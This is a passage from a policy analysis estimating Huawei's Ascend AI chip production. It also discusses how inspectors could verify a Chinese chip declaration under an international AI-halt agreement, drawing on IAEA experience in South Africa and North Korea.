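The TSMC dies may also have hidden SMIC's progress. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but thought Huawei would lack the memory to finish them all. If they were right, SMIC made about 2.5 million dies in a year when Huawei shipped fewer than 1.5 million, and at least a million went into storage, where shipment figures would not have counted them.

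The foreign memory led to the opposite mistake about 2026. Samsung had directly supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks. Patel and colleagues expected China to run short by the end of 2025, so they forecast that Huawei's output would fall by more than half in 2026. According to Epoch AI, it nearly doubled. Some of the foreign memory lasted longer than expected, and Huawei designed the 950PR to work without HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but memory speed matters less for processing a model's input, which is the 950PR's main job.

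These stocks also make the trend hard to see. In Epoch AI's model, the Ascends that use Chinese HBM add up to about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and around a million in 2028, roughly an eightfold increase in what China can make with its own HBM. But the 2028 figure is only slightly above Huawei's total for 2026, so an inspector who looked only at totals could mistake this rapid expansion for flat output.

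### The estimates in one unit

The Institute for Progress (IFP) measures output in B300-equivalents, named for an Nvidia chip newer than the H100. It treats 275,000 910Cs as 55,000 B300-equivalents, or five to one. Epoch AI counts a 910C as 0.79 H100-equivalents, which makes a B300-equivalent about 3.9 H100-equivalents. IFP's 2026 range for Huawei, 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, is therefore 240,000 to 630,000 H100-equivalents.

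The low end of that range is the SemiAnalysis forecast. The high end comes from a September 2025 Bloomberg report, which appears in Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. People familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that Huawei would make 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new four-die chip in 2026, which adds up to 1.6 million dies. They put the 2025 figure at up to a million dies. Both figures include dies Huawei already had in stock, so they measure what Huawei could sell rather than what SMIC would make.

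In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Patel and colleagues call this figure "significantly off the mark", but they and Kessler may have been counting different things. Gulf News reported that Huawei told customers in 2025 it was ready to sell them 200,000 910Cs, and that it reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly for state projects.

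| Source | Year | Published figure | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | At most 200,000 chips | 160,000 |
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | 2025 | Up to 1 million dies | 370,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 chips | 580,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | About 300,000 chips | 240,000 |
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million dies | 630,000 |
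| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips | 880,000 |

The first row is calculated as if all 200,000 chips were 910Cs, and the Bloomberg rows use IFP's conversion of dies into computing capacity. In both years the highest estimate is three to four times the lowest.

Epoch AI's estimate is 640,000 H100-equivalents higher than the SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026, and four assumptions account for the whole difference. Epoch AI adds 380,000 for the 950PR, 340,000 for 910Cs with leftover foreign memory and 40,000 for smuggled memory, but expects about 120,000 less from Chinese HBM than SemiAnalysis did. Wafer capacity does not contribute to the difference, because both assume that SMIC can make all the dies Huawei needs.

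Bloomberg's figure falls between the two largely because the plan was for different products. It included no 950PRs, which now make up half of Epoch AI's total, and it included more 910Cs than Epoch AI thinks the remaining memory could support. The four-die chip has not appeared.

The estimates are also not fully independent, because several rely on SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI uses its figures for Chinese memory production, and the low end of IFP's range is a SemiAnalysis forecast. If SemiAnalysis has misjudged CXMT, several of the estimates are wrong together. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026), written testimony to a Senate committee in June, repeated the IFP range, whose low end was by then nine months old and left out the 950PR. David Feith is a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, and the range is not a government estimate.

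Some analysts seem unaware of each other's work. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, released by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, tests a "very aggressive" case in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. It describes 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier.

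These figures cover only Huawei, but a halt regime would have to count chips from every Chinese designer. The investment research firm Bernstein put the other designers' combined output at half of Huawei's in 2025, according to IFP. The same proportion in 2026 would add 440,000 H100-equivalents to Epoch AI's figure. There is little public evidence about these companies. One of them, Iluvatar CoreX, doubled its ByteDance shipments to 100,000 chips in 2026, according to a Reuters report that the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) cites in *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026).

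### Huawei's statements in September 2026

Huawei talked about its supply at length in September 2026 but did not publish an output figure. 虎嗅网's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026) records a discussion between journalists and Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of the company. He said that the volume of 950PRs on the market was not yet large. Systems built on the 950DT were still in testing, and he expected to supply them at scale at the end of 2026 or the beginning of 2027. Huawei was selling every Ascend it could make, but Chinese customers wanted far more. Xu expected supply and demand to balance worldwide in about 2029, and perhaps later in China.

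His comments make Epoch AI's 2026 estimate look somewhat high, at least as a count of chips that customers receive that year. If all 320,000 950DTs arrive after December, the total falls from 880,000 H100-equivalents to about 720,000. If Huawei also delivers only half of the 950PRs, the total falls to about 530,000, below the Bloomberg figure. Some of the late chips would still count as 2026 production, because a plant can finish a chip weeks before a customer installs it. A first 950DT cluster started operating in November, though.

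Huawei has a reason to stress shortages because it wants its suppliers to expand, and Xu urged them to produce more and faster. But he also said that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, based on the sales Huawei could track, though he gave no market shares.

Another executive, Richard Yu, cast some doubt on the assumption that memory is the only limit. At a press event on 29 September, a journalist asked how Huawei divides advanced chips between phones and AI. According to 虎嗅网, Yu answered that China's advanced chipmaking capacity could not keep up with demand and that Ascend chips also needed that capacity, although Huawei could broadly meet its current needs for phones. Epoch AI acknowledges that its figures for Chinese HBM become upper limits if processor dies are scarce.

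Prices suggest that memory is at least part of the problem. The same 虎嗅网 article cites a Reuters report that sellers were quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT card, up 20% to 50% in two months, and that the rising cost of HBM was pushing up prices. Quotes for the 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. A price rise confirms a shortage but doesn't show how many cards are being made, since strong demand can raise prices even while output grows.

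The most useful figure from September came from another rotating chairman, David Wang, who said Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, its name for large groups of linked chips, to more than 370 customers. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) notes that he did not say how many chips each one contained. Xu, however, described the 910C supernode as a 384-chip system and said Huawei had delivered over a thousand. At full size, a thousand of them hold 384,000 chips.

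That number is a minimum for all 910Cs delivered to date. It is well below the 653,000 that Patel and colleagues count for 2025 alone, but the two are consistent because Huawei also sells 910Cs in smaller servers and uses some itself. It could also be consistent with the Commerce Department's 200,000 if Huawei delivered most of the rest in 2026.

Wang also announced that the next training chip, the 960DT, would arrive in the first quarter of 2027. Peddie (2026) calculates in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that this is three quarters earlier than planned. The 960 generation should be twice as powerful as the 950, so an estimate for 2027 in units will need a new conversion.

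### Checking an estimate against sales

Revenue can be used to check output estimates without relying on wafer or memory data. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders already received from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. *Huawei's AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China*, on the Financial Times' Chinese site (FT中文网), also reports an increase of at least 60%, possibly from the same sources.

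Dividing revenue by Epoch AI's units gives an average of about $9,400 a chip in 2025 and $8,000 in 2026. The average fell even though prices rose, which the cheaper 950PR could explain. The 2026 revenue total of $12 billion is harder to reconcile with the unit estimates. At the price quoted in early 2026 and roughly 7 yuan to the dollar, 750,000 950PRs would bring in $6.4 billion. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT, so 320,000 of those would bring in another $6.4 billion. Those two models alone would exceed the total, without counting any of the 430,000 910Cs.

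Huawei may be making fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks, or keeping more of them for its own cloud. Large customers may also pay much less than the quoted prices, and the projection leaves out orders that came later in the year. A 30% discount would raise the implied number of chips by more than 40%. Analysts can therefore use revenue to rule out very low and very high counts, but not to decide between Epoch AI's estimate and Bloomberg's.

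### What an outside estimate can detect

These methods could catch a very large lie. If China declared that Huawei had made 300,000 Ascends in 2026, revenue of $12 billion would imply an average price of $40,000, which is more than sellers were quoting in September for the most expensive model. The other states could reasonably refuse to accept the declaration until China explained the difference. They would have much less reason to challenge a declaration of one million, which is within the range of credible estimates, even if the true number were 1.5 million.

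Outside estimates are far too imprecise to detect a diversion of a few percent. In the calculation for the 910C, raising the assumed packaging yield from 80% to 81% adds 13,000 chips to the total, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is three times the significant quantity. No outsider knows Huawei's packaging yield to within one percentage point, and several other assumptions in the calculation are at least as uncertain.

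Sales figures would not reveal the loss either. About 6,300 Ascend 950s equal 3,200 H100-equivalents, and at the 950PR's September price they would cost around $72 million, or 0.6% of Huawei's projected revenue. If the Chinese government took the chips directly from a packaging plant, they might never appear in revenue.

Intelligence agencies can probably estimate output more accurately than public analysts, since they can intercept messages and recruit people inside the plants. But the one official American figure is the lowest in the table, a quarter of the SemiAnalysis count for the same year, and nobody has published enough evidence to show which is right. Other parties to an agreement would also struggle to act on an intelligence estimate they could not examine.

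The estimates are still useful before inspections begin because they show which facts would remove the most uncertainty. While memory is the main constraint, wafer capacity matters far less than how many 950PRs Huawei has finished and how many foreign HBM stacks it had left at the start of 2026. Those two items account for 720,000 of Epoch AI's 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Huawei could establish both from its own production and warehouse records.

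## What China would declare and how the opening inventory would be checked

With Huawei's production and warehouse records, inspectors could determine most of what outside analysts can only estimate. A halt regime would obtain such figures through a production declaration, in which a state formally reports its chip plants, their inputs and output, and its stocks. China's declaration would have to cover every chip designer and manufacturer on its territory, not only Huawei.

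### What a useful declaration contains

Scher and colleagues leave the exact contents to an annex that negotiators would write, but they say monitoring should cover the fabrication of HBM and processor dies, testing, packaging and assembly. The following list is inferred from how Huawei's suppliers make Ascend chips.

| Item | Why inspectors need it | Why China might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Every plant able to make AI processor dies or HBM | A line that makes phone processors today can switch to Ascends | Some plants may also make military chips |
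| Packaging and test sites | Stored dies and memory become usable chips there | Mild commercial interest |
| Production equipment | The machines limit how many wafers a plant can process | Serial numbers may identify sellers who broke export controls |
| Monthly wafer starts, by product | All later calculations begin with this figure | Rivals would learn each designer's share of capacity |
| Output by chip type | Inspectors need it to convert chips into H100-equivalents | Together with wafer starts, it gives away the yield |
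| Serial numbers | Inspectors can match a chip in a data centre to a plant's records | Consecutive numbers give away total output |
| Scrap | Managers could record good dies as failures | It gives away the yield |
| Shipments and recipients | Inspectors need to know where to look for the chips | Some buyers are probably military or intelligence bodies |
| Stocks of dies, memory and unfinished wafers | Every later account starts from them | Foreign governments would learn how long Huawei could survive an embargo |

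Yield is the main commercial secret at stake, and the American officials who set export controls would want to know it as much as SMIC's competitors would. But inspectors can hardly do without the figure, because a plant that understated its yield could keep the working dies it didn't report.

The names of recipients are probably the most militarily sensitive item, but there is a precedent for disclosing even more sensitive information. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

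Negotiators would also have to decide what "able to make" means. SMIC makes Ascends on 7-nanometre-class lines, but the MIRI draft defines an advanced chip as anything made on a 28-nanometre process or better. A list of all Chinese plants at that level would be long, and most of them could not make an Ascend today. It still seems worth having, because 28-nanometre plants use the same general type of scanner as SMIC's 7-nanometre lines, and an owner could upgrade a plant.

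### The cluster register and Baker's chip accounts

The MIRI draft is more specific about chips already in data centres. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each party would submit a register of all its clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Each party would update its register at least every 90 days.

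Between updates, a party would have to announce any chip transfer 14 days in advance and wait for approval. Broken chips would stay in the inventory until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner could not remove working chips from it by reporting them as faulty. The draft also bans salvaging parts without permission, which is sensible when memory is scarce.

A register of AI chip clusters would still miss much of what matters at the start. It would not cover memory stacks, and it is doubtful whether it would cover unpackaged dies. The draft has inspectors monitor the plants that make these parts, but its register does not include the stocks those plants have already built up.

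The deadlines are also a problem. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026, Huawei would finish about 290,000 H100-equivalents during the first 120 days, 90 times the suggested significant quantity of 3,200. Some of those chips could disappear before anyone listed them unless inspectors were already in the plants. The 90-day updates would be too slow to catch the larger loss considered earlier, 8,800 H100-equivalents, which inspectors would need to notice within about 70 days. According to an appendix to the MIRI draft, governments are not expected to finish registering clusters of around 16 H100-equivalents until the second year, long after the 120-day deadline.

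Baker describes similar duties in a hypothetical treaty, which is not meant as a policy proposal. Each state would report the existence, location, specifications and identifiers not only of its advanced AI chips but also of the equipment that makes them. It could keep data-centre chips only in plants, data centres, storage sites and disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. A chip found anywhere else would be a violation in itself.

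A Chinese declaration would need Baker's equipment accounts for the fabs, the MIRI register for the data centres, and a separate account for stocks of dies, memory and wafers.

### Correctness and completeness

The IAEA has to verify that what states report is both correct and complete, as the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International explains. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out, so China could submit a correct declaration that omitted a fab.

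Inspectors can test the correctness of the declaration by sampling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a registry of chips and visits to data centres to confirm that a random selection is present. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing, *n* random checks will find at least one missing chip with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

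Suppose the register lists 2.8 million Ascends, roughly the number analysts think Huawei will have shipped from 2024 to 2026. If 6,300 are missing (about one significant quantity of Ascend 950s), some 1,000 random checks, a manageable number, would give a 90% chance of finding a gap. A single missing chip might be a clerical error, so inspectors who found one would draw a larger sample. Baker suggests that each site should also hold its chips for a minimum period, so that managers cannot keep saying a requested chip has just been shipped.

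Sampling serial numbers from China's list cannot show that the list is complete, because inspectors can draw only numbers that are on it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, includes the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements. China can prove that a chip exists by showing it to inspectors, but it has no comparable way to prove that there are no others.

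Baker lists three ways a state could make AI chips in secret. It could under-report the output of machines it has declared, hide extra machines in a declared fab, or build a fab that it never declares. The first makes the declaration incorrect, and the other two make it incomplete. In the nuclear case, Baker finds no instance of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, but those safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

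### Counting what already exists

The completeness of China's declaration would be hardest to judge at the start, because Chinese firms would have built up the entire opening inventory, meaning the chips, dies and memory that exist on the day the agreement begins, without inspection. Scher and Thiergart note that millions of AI chips already exist and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. They expect new chips to be much easier to track, since fewer than 20 plants in the world fabricate the most advanced ones.

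Chips already sold are the largest part of the inventory. Scher and colleagues propose tracing them through several years of sales records from manufacturers, including Huawei, with foreign inspectors checking samples of those records. The records should identify the first buyer of an Ascend chip. They are less useful for chips that the buyer has resold, and there may be no invoices for chips Huawei kept for its own cloud business.

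Die banks, which are stocks of finished but unpackaged dies, are far easier to hide. The 6,300 Ascend 950s in a significant quantity need 12,600 dies, or nearly 16,000 if one package in five fails. Laid flat, these would cover a little over six square metres, and in trays they would fit in a cupboard. If the SemiAnalysis estimates for 2025 are right, SMIC put at least a million dies into storage that year.

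HBM is about as easy to store as dies, but a secret project would also need dies to use it. The 950PR probably works without HBM, so someone with a hidden stock of 950 dies might be able to finish them without it too. If inspectors have to choose, they should probably spend more effort on the die banks than on HBM stocks.

Nobody knows how many working chips the wafers in process will yield, because a half-finished wafer has no working circuits to test. If an Ascend takes about eight months to make, as JP Morgan estimates, inspectors who arrive on the first day would wait about eight months for the last of these wafers to become finished chips. Until then, they could record only the number of wafers, their intended product and a range for the likely yield. Counting the wafers should be easy, since fabs move them in numbered carriers and track each carrier with software.

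All these counts should refer to the same day. Otherwise a packaging firm could count dies on Monday and ship them on Tuesday, and the next firm could say that they had not arrived when it took stock. The parties could fix a reference date and allow some weeks for the paperwork, as the IAEA did with South Africa.

### South Africa's reconstructed inventory

South Africa signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA on 16 September 1991. By then it had been enriching uranium for well over a decade in plants the agency did not inspect. At the end of October it submitted a list of its nuclear material as of 30 September, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the list was complete.

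According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), South Africa first offered the operating records of the closed pilot plant that had made highly enriched uranium. When the inspectors considered these insufficient, it handed over accounting and operating records for both of its enrichment plants, along with records of its past imports and transfers of material and of the pilot plant's electricity consumption since 1980. Safeguards rules required states to keep records for only five years, but luckily South Africa had kept many from as far back as the mid-1970s.

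The inspectors used the records to draw up a balance for uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. The amount fed into a plant should equal the amount in the enriched product plus the amount in the leftover depleted uranium. The figures did not match at either plant. Managers at the pilot plant had measured the valuable enriched uranium carefully but had no formal programme for measuring the depleted uranium, which was worth little, and this may have been the reason. The pilot plant's records of electricity use, equipment availability, feed and product were consistent with one another and with the declared output over 15 years. In September 1992 the inspectors reported no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

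Six months later, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and then given them up. The country's earlier declaration of nuclear material already included the uranium from those weapons. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South African technicians had removed all the highly enriched uranium from the weapons, melted it down and returned it to the civilian stock shortly before the agreement took effect. But the 1992 inspection had not uncovered the weapons programme. The team had visited Vastrap, a desert site where South Africa had dug two shafts for nuclear tests in the 1970s, and its report describes a metal building there but no shafts.

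The inspectors returned and examined many thousands more records, along with technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the pilot plant, which greatly reduced the discrepancy in the balance. They also calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, and found the declared amount consistent with it. Some gaps remained, including how much natural and depleted uranium went into the weapons programme, which nobody had recorded because officials had regarded it as ordinary metal.

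A Chinese inventory would be a much larger job. The South African work took nearly two years, even though the government cooperated and most of the effort went into one plant. The inspectors concluded only that the figures were consistent, which is weaker than proof. If similar work on 2.8 million Ascends left a 1% uncertainty, that would be 28,000 chips, or more than four significant quantities if they were all 950s.

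South Africa also refused to name the foreign suppliers of some of its uranium, so the inspectors never saw the shipping documents. China might ask for the same discretion about smuggled HBM. Agreeing would be a bigger concession here, because inspectors would need a full count of foreign HBM to check the declared number of 910Cs, and they would have only Chinese records for the smuggled part.

### North Korea's contradicted declaration

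North Korea submitted its first declaration on 4 May 1992, and within about two months inspectors had found it inconsistent with their measurements. The country said it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste from the process. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, and it changes at a known rate afterwards, so plutonium and waste from a single batch should match. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) states that the plutonium and waste matched neither each other nor the declared history of the fuel.

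The samples showed that North Korea's declaration was wrong. The IAEA explained that the composition of the waste indicated undeclared plutonium, but the amount could have been grams or kilograms. To find out how much there was, the agency asked for more records and for access to two sites that it believed held nuclear waste. North Korea refused, arguing that the sites were military and that the agency had relied on information from a third party. Baker attributes that information to American intelligence. In April 1993 the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance.

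A year later North Korea began to destroy the remaining evidence by unloading the fuel from its reactor. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, warned in a report quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1994) that within days inspectors would lose the chance to select and secure fuel rods for measurement. About a decade after the original declaration, the IAEA still could not verify it. Inspectors have since lost the access they had, and the agency said in September 2022 that it had not been to any North Korean site since April 2009, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

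South Africa's figures did not add up at first either. Its government responded by producing more records, whereas North Korea kept inspectors out of the sites that might have explained its own discrepancy. A first Chinese declaration would almost certainly contain errors because so many firms are involved. The other parties would probably learn more from how China answered questions about a discrepancy than from the discrepancy itself. The agreement should let China correct errors without penalty for some months.

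### What fab records could replace

Inspectors could reconstruct Chinese production from the same kinds of evidence used in South Africa. Purchases of blank wafers would take the place of the uranium feed register, and lithography scanner logs would show how long the scanners ran and how many wafers they exposed. After fabrication, testers record which dies on each wafer work, so inspectors could use those records to count the working dies.

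These records should be better than South Africa's in one respect, because fab engineers study failed dies closely to raise the yield and so have a commercial reason to count their waste. They have much less reason to care where the rejects go afterwards. Electricity data would be less useful than at an enrichment plant, since it could confirm that a fab was running but could hardly show whether the wafers held Ascend chips or phone processors.

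Inspectors could also compare records between companies, because different Chinese firms handle different stages of production. When SMIC ships dies to a packaging firm, both companies record the delivery, and Huawei pays for it. A manager who hid a diversion at one firm would therefore leave a mismatch with the records at another. This check is weaker against the Chinese government, which could order all the firms to change their books, and digital logs are easier to rewrite than 15 years of paper records. South Africa gave the IAEA specimens of its original records as well as copies. Chinese firms could do something similar by depositing digital fingerprints of their existing logs as soon as negotiations began. The fingerprints would not reveal what the logs contain, but inspectors could use them to detect any later change.

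The comparison with North Korea has a more serious weakness. Baker sees no obvious equivalent in AI to environmental sampling, in which inspectors detect enrichment from the particles it releases. A finished chip does carry some evidence of its origin. Teardowns have shown that TSMC made dies for earlier Ascend chips, and many modern processors also store a code identifying the batch and wafer they came from. If Ascend chips do this, a batch code missing from SMIC's declared records would be strong evidence of undeclared production.

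Inspectors would first have to find such a chip, though. In North Korea, the waste at a declared plant was evidence of plutonium elsewhere. Moving a die from SMIC to a secret warehouse does not alter the dies that remain, and once someone has deleted its entries from the logs, the plant may hold no other trace of it. The agreement should therefore ban the deletion of production records from the day it is signed, and preferably from the day talks begin. If the agreement started in 2027, even the five-year rule that applied to South Africa would reach back to 2022 and cover most of the Ascends that Huawei has ever shipped.

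## Monitoring chip plants, memory plants and packaging plants

A government that wanted to hide chips could order several companies to change their records to match, so inspectors would have to count some of the wafers, dies or chips themselves. They couldn't watch every step, because a wafer goes through hundreds in the fab alone, so they would have to choose a few places to count.

### Six places to count

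| Counting point | What inspectors count | Who must be present | What the count reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers entering the fab | Boxes of wafers | Visiting auditors | The fab's total activity | Which product each wafer becomes |
| Processed wafers leaving the fab | Wafers of each product | A resident team at the exit | How SMIC divides its capacity | How many dies work |
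| Dies after testing | Working dies and rejects | Inspectors on the test floor | Yield | Good dies recorded as rejects |
| HBM stacks | Finished stacks | Inspectors wherever firms stack the memory | Chinese HBM output | Smuggled stacks, and chips without HBM |
| Finished packages | Working chips of each model | A resident team at each packaging plant | Each designer's output | Dies sent to a secret packaging line |
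| Assembled servers | Chips in each server | Visiting inspectors | Orders and customers | Chips that never reach a server |

Diversion is easiest between testing and packaging, when the dies take up little space and someone has already removed the defective ones. To make one significant quantity, 3,200 H100-equivalents or about 6,300 Ascend 950s, SMIC would have to process about 330 wafers, assuming that 35% of the dies work and one package in five fails. Those wafers would fit in 14 standard 25-wafer carriers. The working dies would weigh about 12 kilograms. Installed in Huawei's largest SuperPoD, the finished chips would take up about 120 cabinets.

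Counting blank wafers is the least informative check, because fabs buy similar wafers for many products and use some only to check their machines. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of tracking materials and parts as "medium" and expect it to take one to three years to set up. They doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI to justify the effort.

Memory plants look more promising, and Scher and colleagues suggest HBM production as one of the first things to monitor. But counting the HBM made in China would currently miss most of the country's AI chip output, because only 16% of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026 use Chinese HBM. That share should rise as the stock of foreign HBM runs out, but the count would still miss the 950PR, which probably has no HBM. Inspectors would also need to visit JCET and Tongfu, not only CXMT, because both are preparing to stack CXMT's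 memory.

### Whether packaging is the best single point

Packaging plants are arguably the best place to count AI chips, because separate parts become a working chip there. A packaging plant handles dies and memory from every source, including old TSMC dies and smuggled Korean HBM. One team could count chips for every designer that uses the plant. The final test shows how many chips work, so inspectors could get a total without knowing SMIC's yield. Packaging firms also have less to hide than fabs do.

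A state could evade monitoring of its known packaging plants by building a second packaging line in secret. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. They judge that tracking every new chip from fabrication to installation would be technically sufficient, because so few companies make AI chips. Their argument about packaging relies on TSMC's dominance of the advanced method used for frontier chips. It does not apply to China, which has several experienced packaging firms and its own makers of bonding machines.

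A secret fab would be far harder to build. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert fab could not make frontier AI chips today, because it would have to be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. The dies are therefore the hardest part for a secret project to make itself.

If inspectors counted only at packaging plants, someone at SMIC could send 12 kilograms of dies to a secret line and the packaging count would still be accurate. If they counted only at the fab's exit, a packaging firm could report working chips as failures. At Epoch AI's estimated output, one extra percentage point of false failures would hide about 11,000 H100-equivalents, more than three significant quantities.

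Counting at the packaging plant would give a better total, but monitoring at the fab exit would be harder to evade. A halt regime that had only one resident team should probably put it at the fab, since deliberate diversion is the main concern. Two teams would be much better, with one counting whole wafers leaving the fab and the other counting finished chips leaving the packaging plant. Every Ascend 950 wafer has about 140 die positions regardless of yield. The plants could account for each position as a die in a chip, a die in a sealed store, or a reject crushed in front of inspectors, so SMIC would gain nothing by reporting a good die as defective.

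### What inspectors would do in the plants

Resident inspectors are common in some private industries. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each American commercial nuclear power plant. But an inspector in a modern fab would mostly see closed boxes moving along overhead tracks between closed machines. Inspectors would be more useful at the exits and storage areas, where they could check the monitoring equipment, choose samples and interview employees.

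Cameras could cover those places at night and between visits. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. A seal is a numbered closure that shows damage if someone opens it. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call the IAEA's seals the most significant precedent for detailed inspection of hardware in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. On a chip line, inspectors could seal die stores and idle machines. They could also seal a crate of wafers at SMIC and have colleagues check the seal at JCET, so no inspector would need to travel with the shipment.

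A state with China's engineering resources might defeat any single device. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that monitoring equipment should reveal tampering, as the IAEA's does, rather than be tamper-proof. This seems sensible inside a plant, where a broken seal gives inspectors a reason to recount the store behind it. It works less well at an exit, because the goods may be gone by the time anyone notices the tampering.

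Exit monitoring is also harder for chips than for nuclear material, because silicon doesn't give off radiation that a detector at a door can pick up, as plutonium does. Guards would have to X-ray bags and parcels. Fab workers already change into special suits to enter the cleanroom, the dust-free area where the machines stand, so the changing area would be a natural place to search them.

Inspectors could use the plant's machines as a rough check on its declared output. Wasil and colleagues suggest using a fab's floor area or number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips it could make. For SMIC, that estimate would be very loose because AI chip output depends heavily on yield and on how many wafers carry phone processors. Scanner logs would narrow the estimate if they also recorded the product on each wafer.

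Random checks would discourage the plant from secretly changing what it made. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes inspecting production lines at random for unregistered AI chips, and registering some of the chipmaking equipment as well as the fabs. On the test floor, inspectors could pick dies from the reject bin and watch staff retest them. Some dies might pass a second test without any cheating, but the plant would have to explain a bin full of working dies.

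Serial numbers would link a count at the plant to later checks at data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would register every powerful AI chip when it is made, under a cryptographic identifier in its hardware or firmware, and warns that such a system could become symbolic without credible checks. In China, Huawei would write the identifiers itself, and on government orders it could give two chips the same number. Inspectors would notice only if they came across both chips. They should therefore watch the packaging plant assign each number, and check that it issues exactly as many numbers as it ships chips.

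### Following chips between companies

Chain of custody is a record of who holds each item at each moment. Under the version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the latest recorded holder is responsible if a chip goes missing, so each company has a reason to watch the next one in the chain. According to the paper, random audits should be enough to catch diversion, because a data centre capable of frontier training needs a large number of chips. This system would work well against a dishonest distributor, but much less well against a diversion ordered by the Chinese government, which could also protect the company that took the blame.

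Researchers disagree about whether inspectors can track every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten would track them all, while *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls this infeasible and recommends tracing a random sample through contracts, shipping manifests and the receiving data centre's records. That paper concerns American exports, which pass through server builders, distributors and resellers in several countries. An Ascend chip changes hands far less often before its first sale, so inspectors could probably track every chip to that point and then trace a sample of resales.

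### How researchers rate these methods

Published ratings of feasibility are generally favourable. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as "high", and estimated that both would take less than a year to set up. Their proposal combines human inspectors with cameras, employee interviews and stock audits. Ansari rates chip registries and supply-chain tracking as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes fab inspections to enforce a maximum number of chips or a list of authorised designs, and satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down.

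These are researchers' judgements based on optimistic assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will in all the major powers, comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. Koopmanschap and Barten assess technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. No state has yet let foreign inspectors count AI chips in a fab.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which six include production tracking but only three include fab inspections. For Nvidia chips, a government might be able to rely on company records, because TSMC and its customers keep separate records under different governments. In China, a tracking system without inspectors could only check Chinese records against other Chinese records.

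### Phone and AI processors on the same lines

Inspectors at SMIC would have to distinguish AI chips from phone processors without shutting down phone processor production. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) reported that SMIC made both Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor and its Ascend 910B on 7-nanometre-class processes, and they believed SMIC was Huawei's main source of Ascend dies. The later teardowns suggest it was not the main source in that period, but the Ascend 950 has probably raised the AI share of SMIC's output since then.

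Scher and colleagues think AI chips are easy to distinguish because they have a large amount of HBM and special circuits for multiplying matrices. Neither feature helps much at SMIC, because packaging firms add the HBM later and phone processors also contain some matrix circuits.

Die size is a simpler test. A wafer that holds about 140 Ascend 950 dies would hold roughly 460 of Huawei's phone processors. A blurred photograph of the wafer would show the difference without revealing circuit detail. Huawei could defeat this test by dividing an AI processor into phone-sized dies, so inspectors should also send a few randomly chosen dies to a laboratory that both sides trust.

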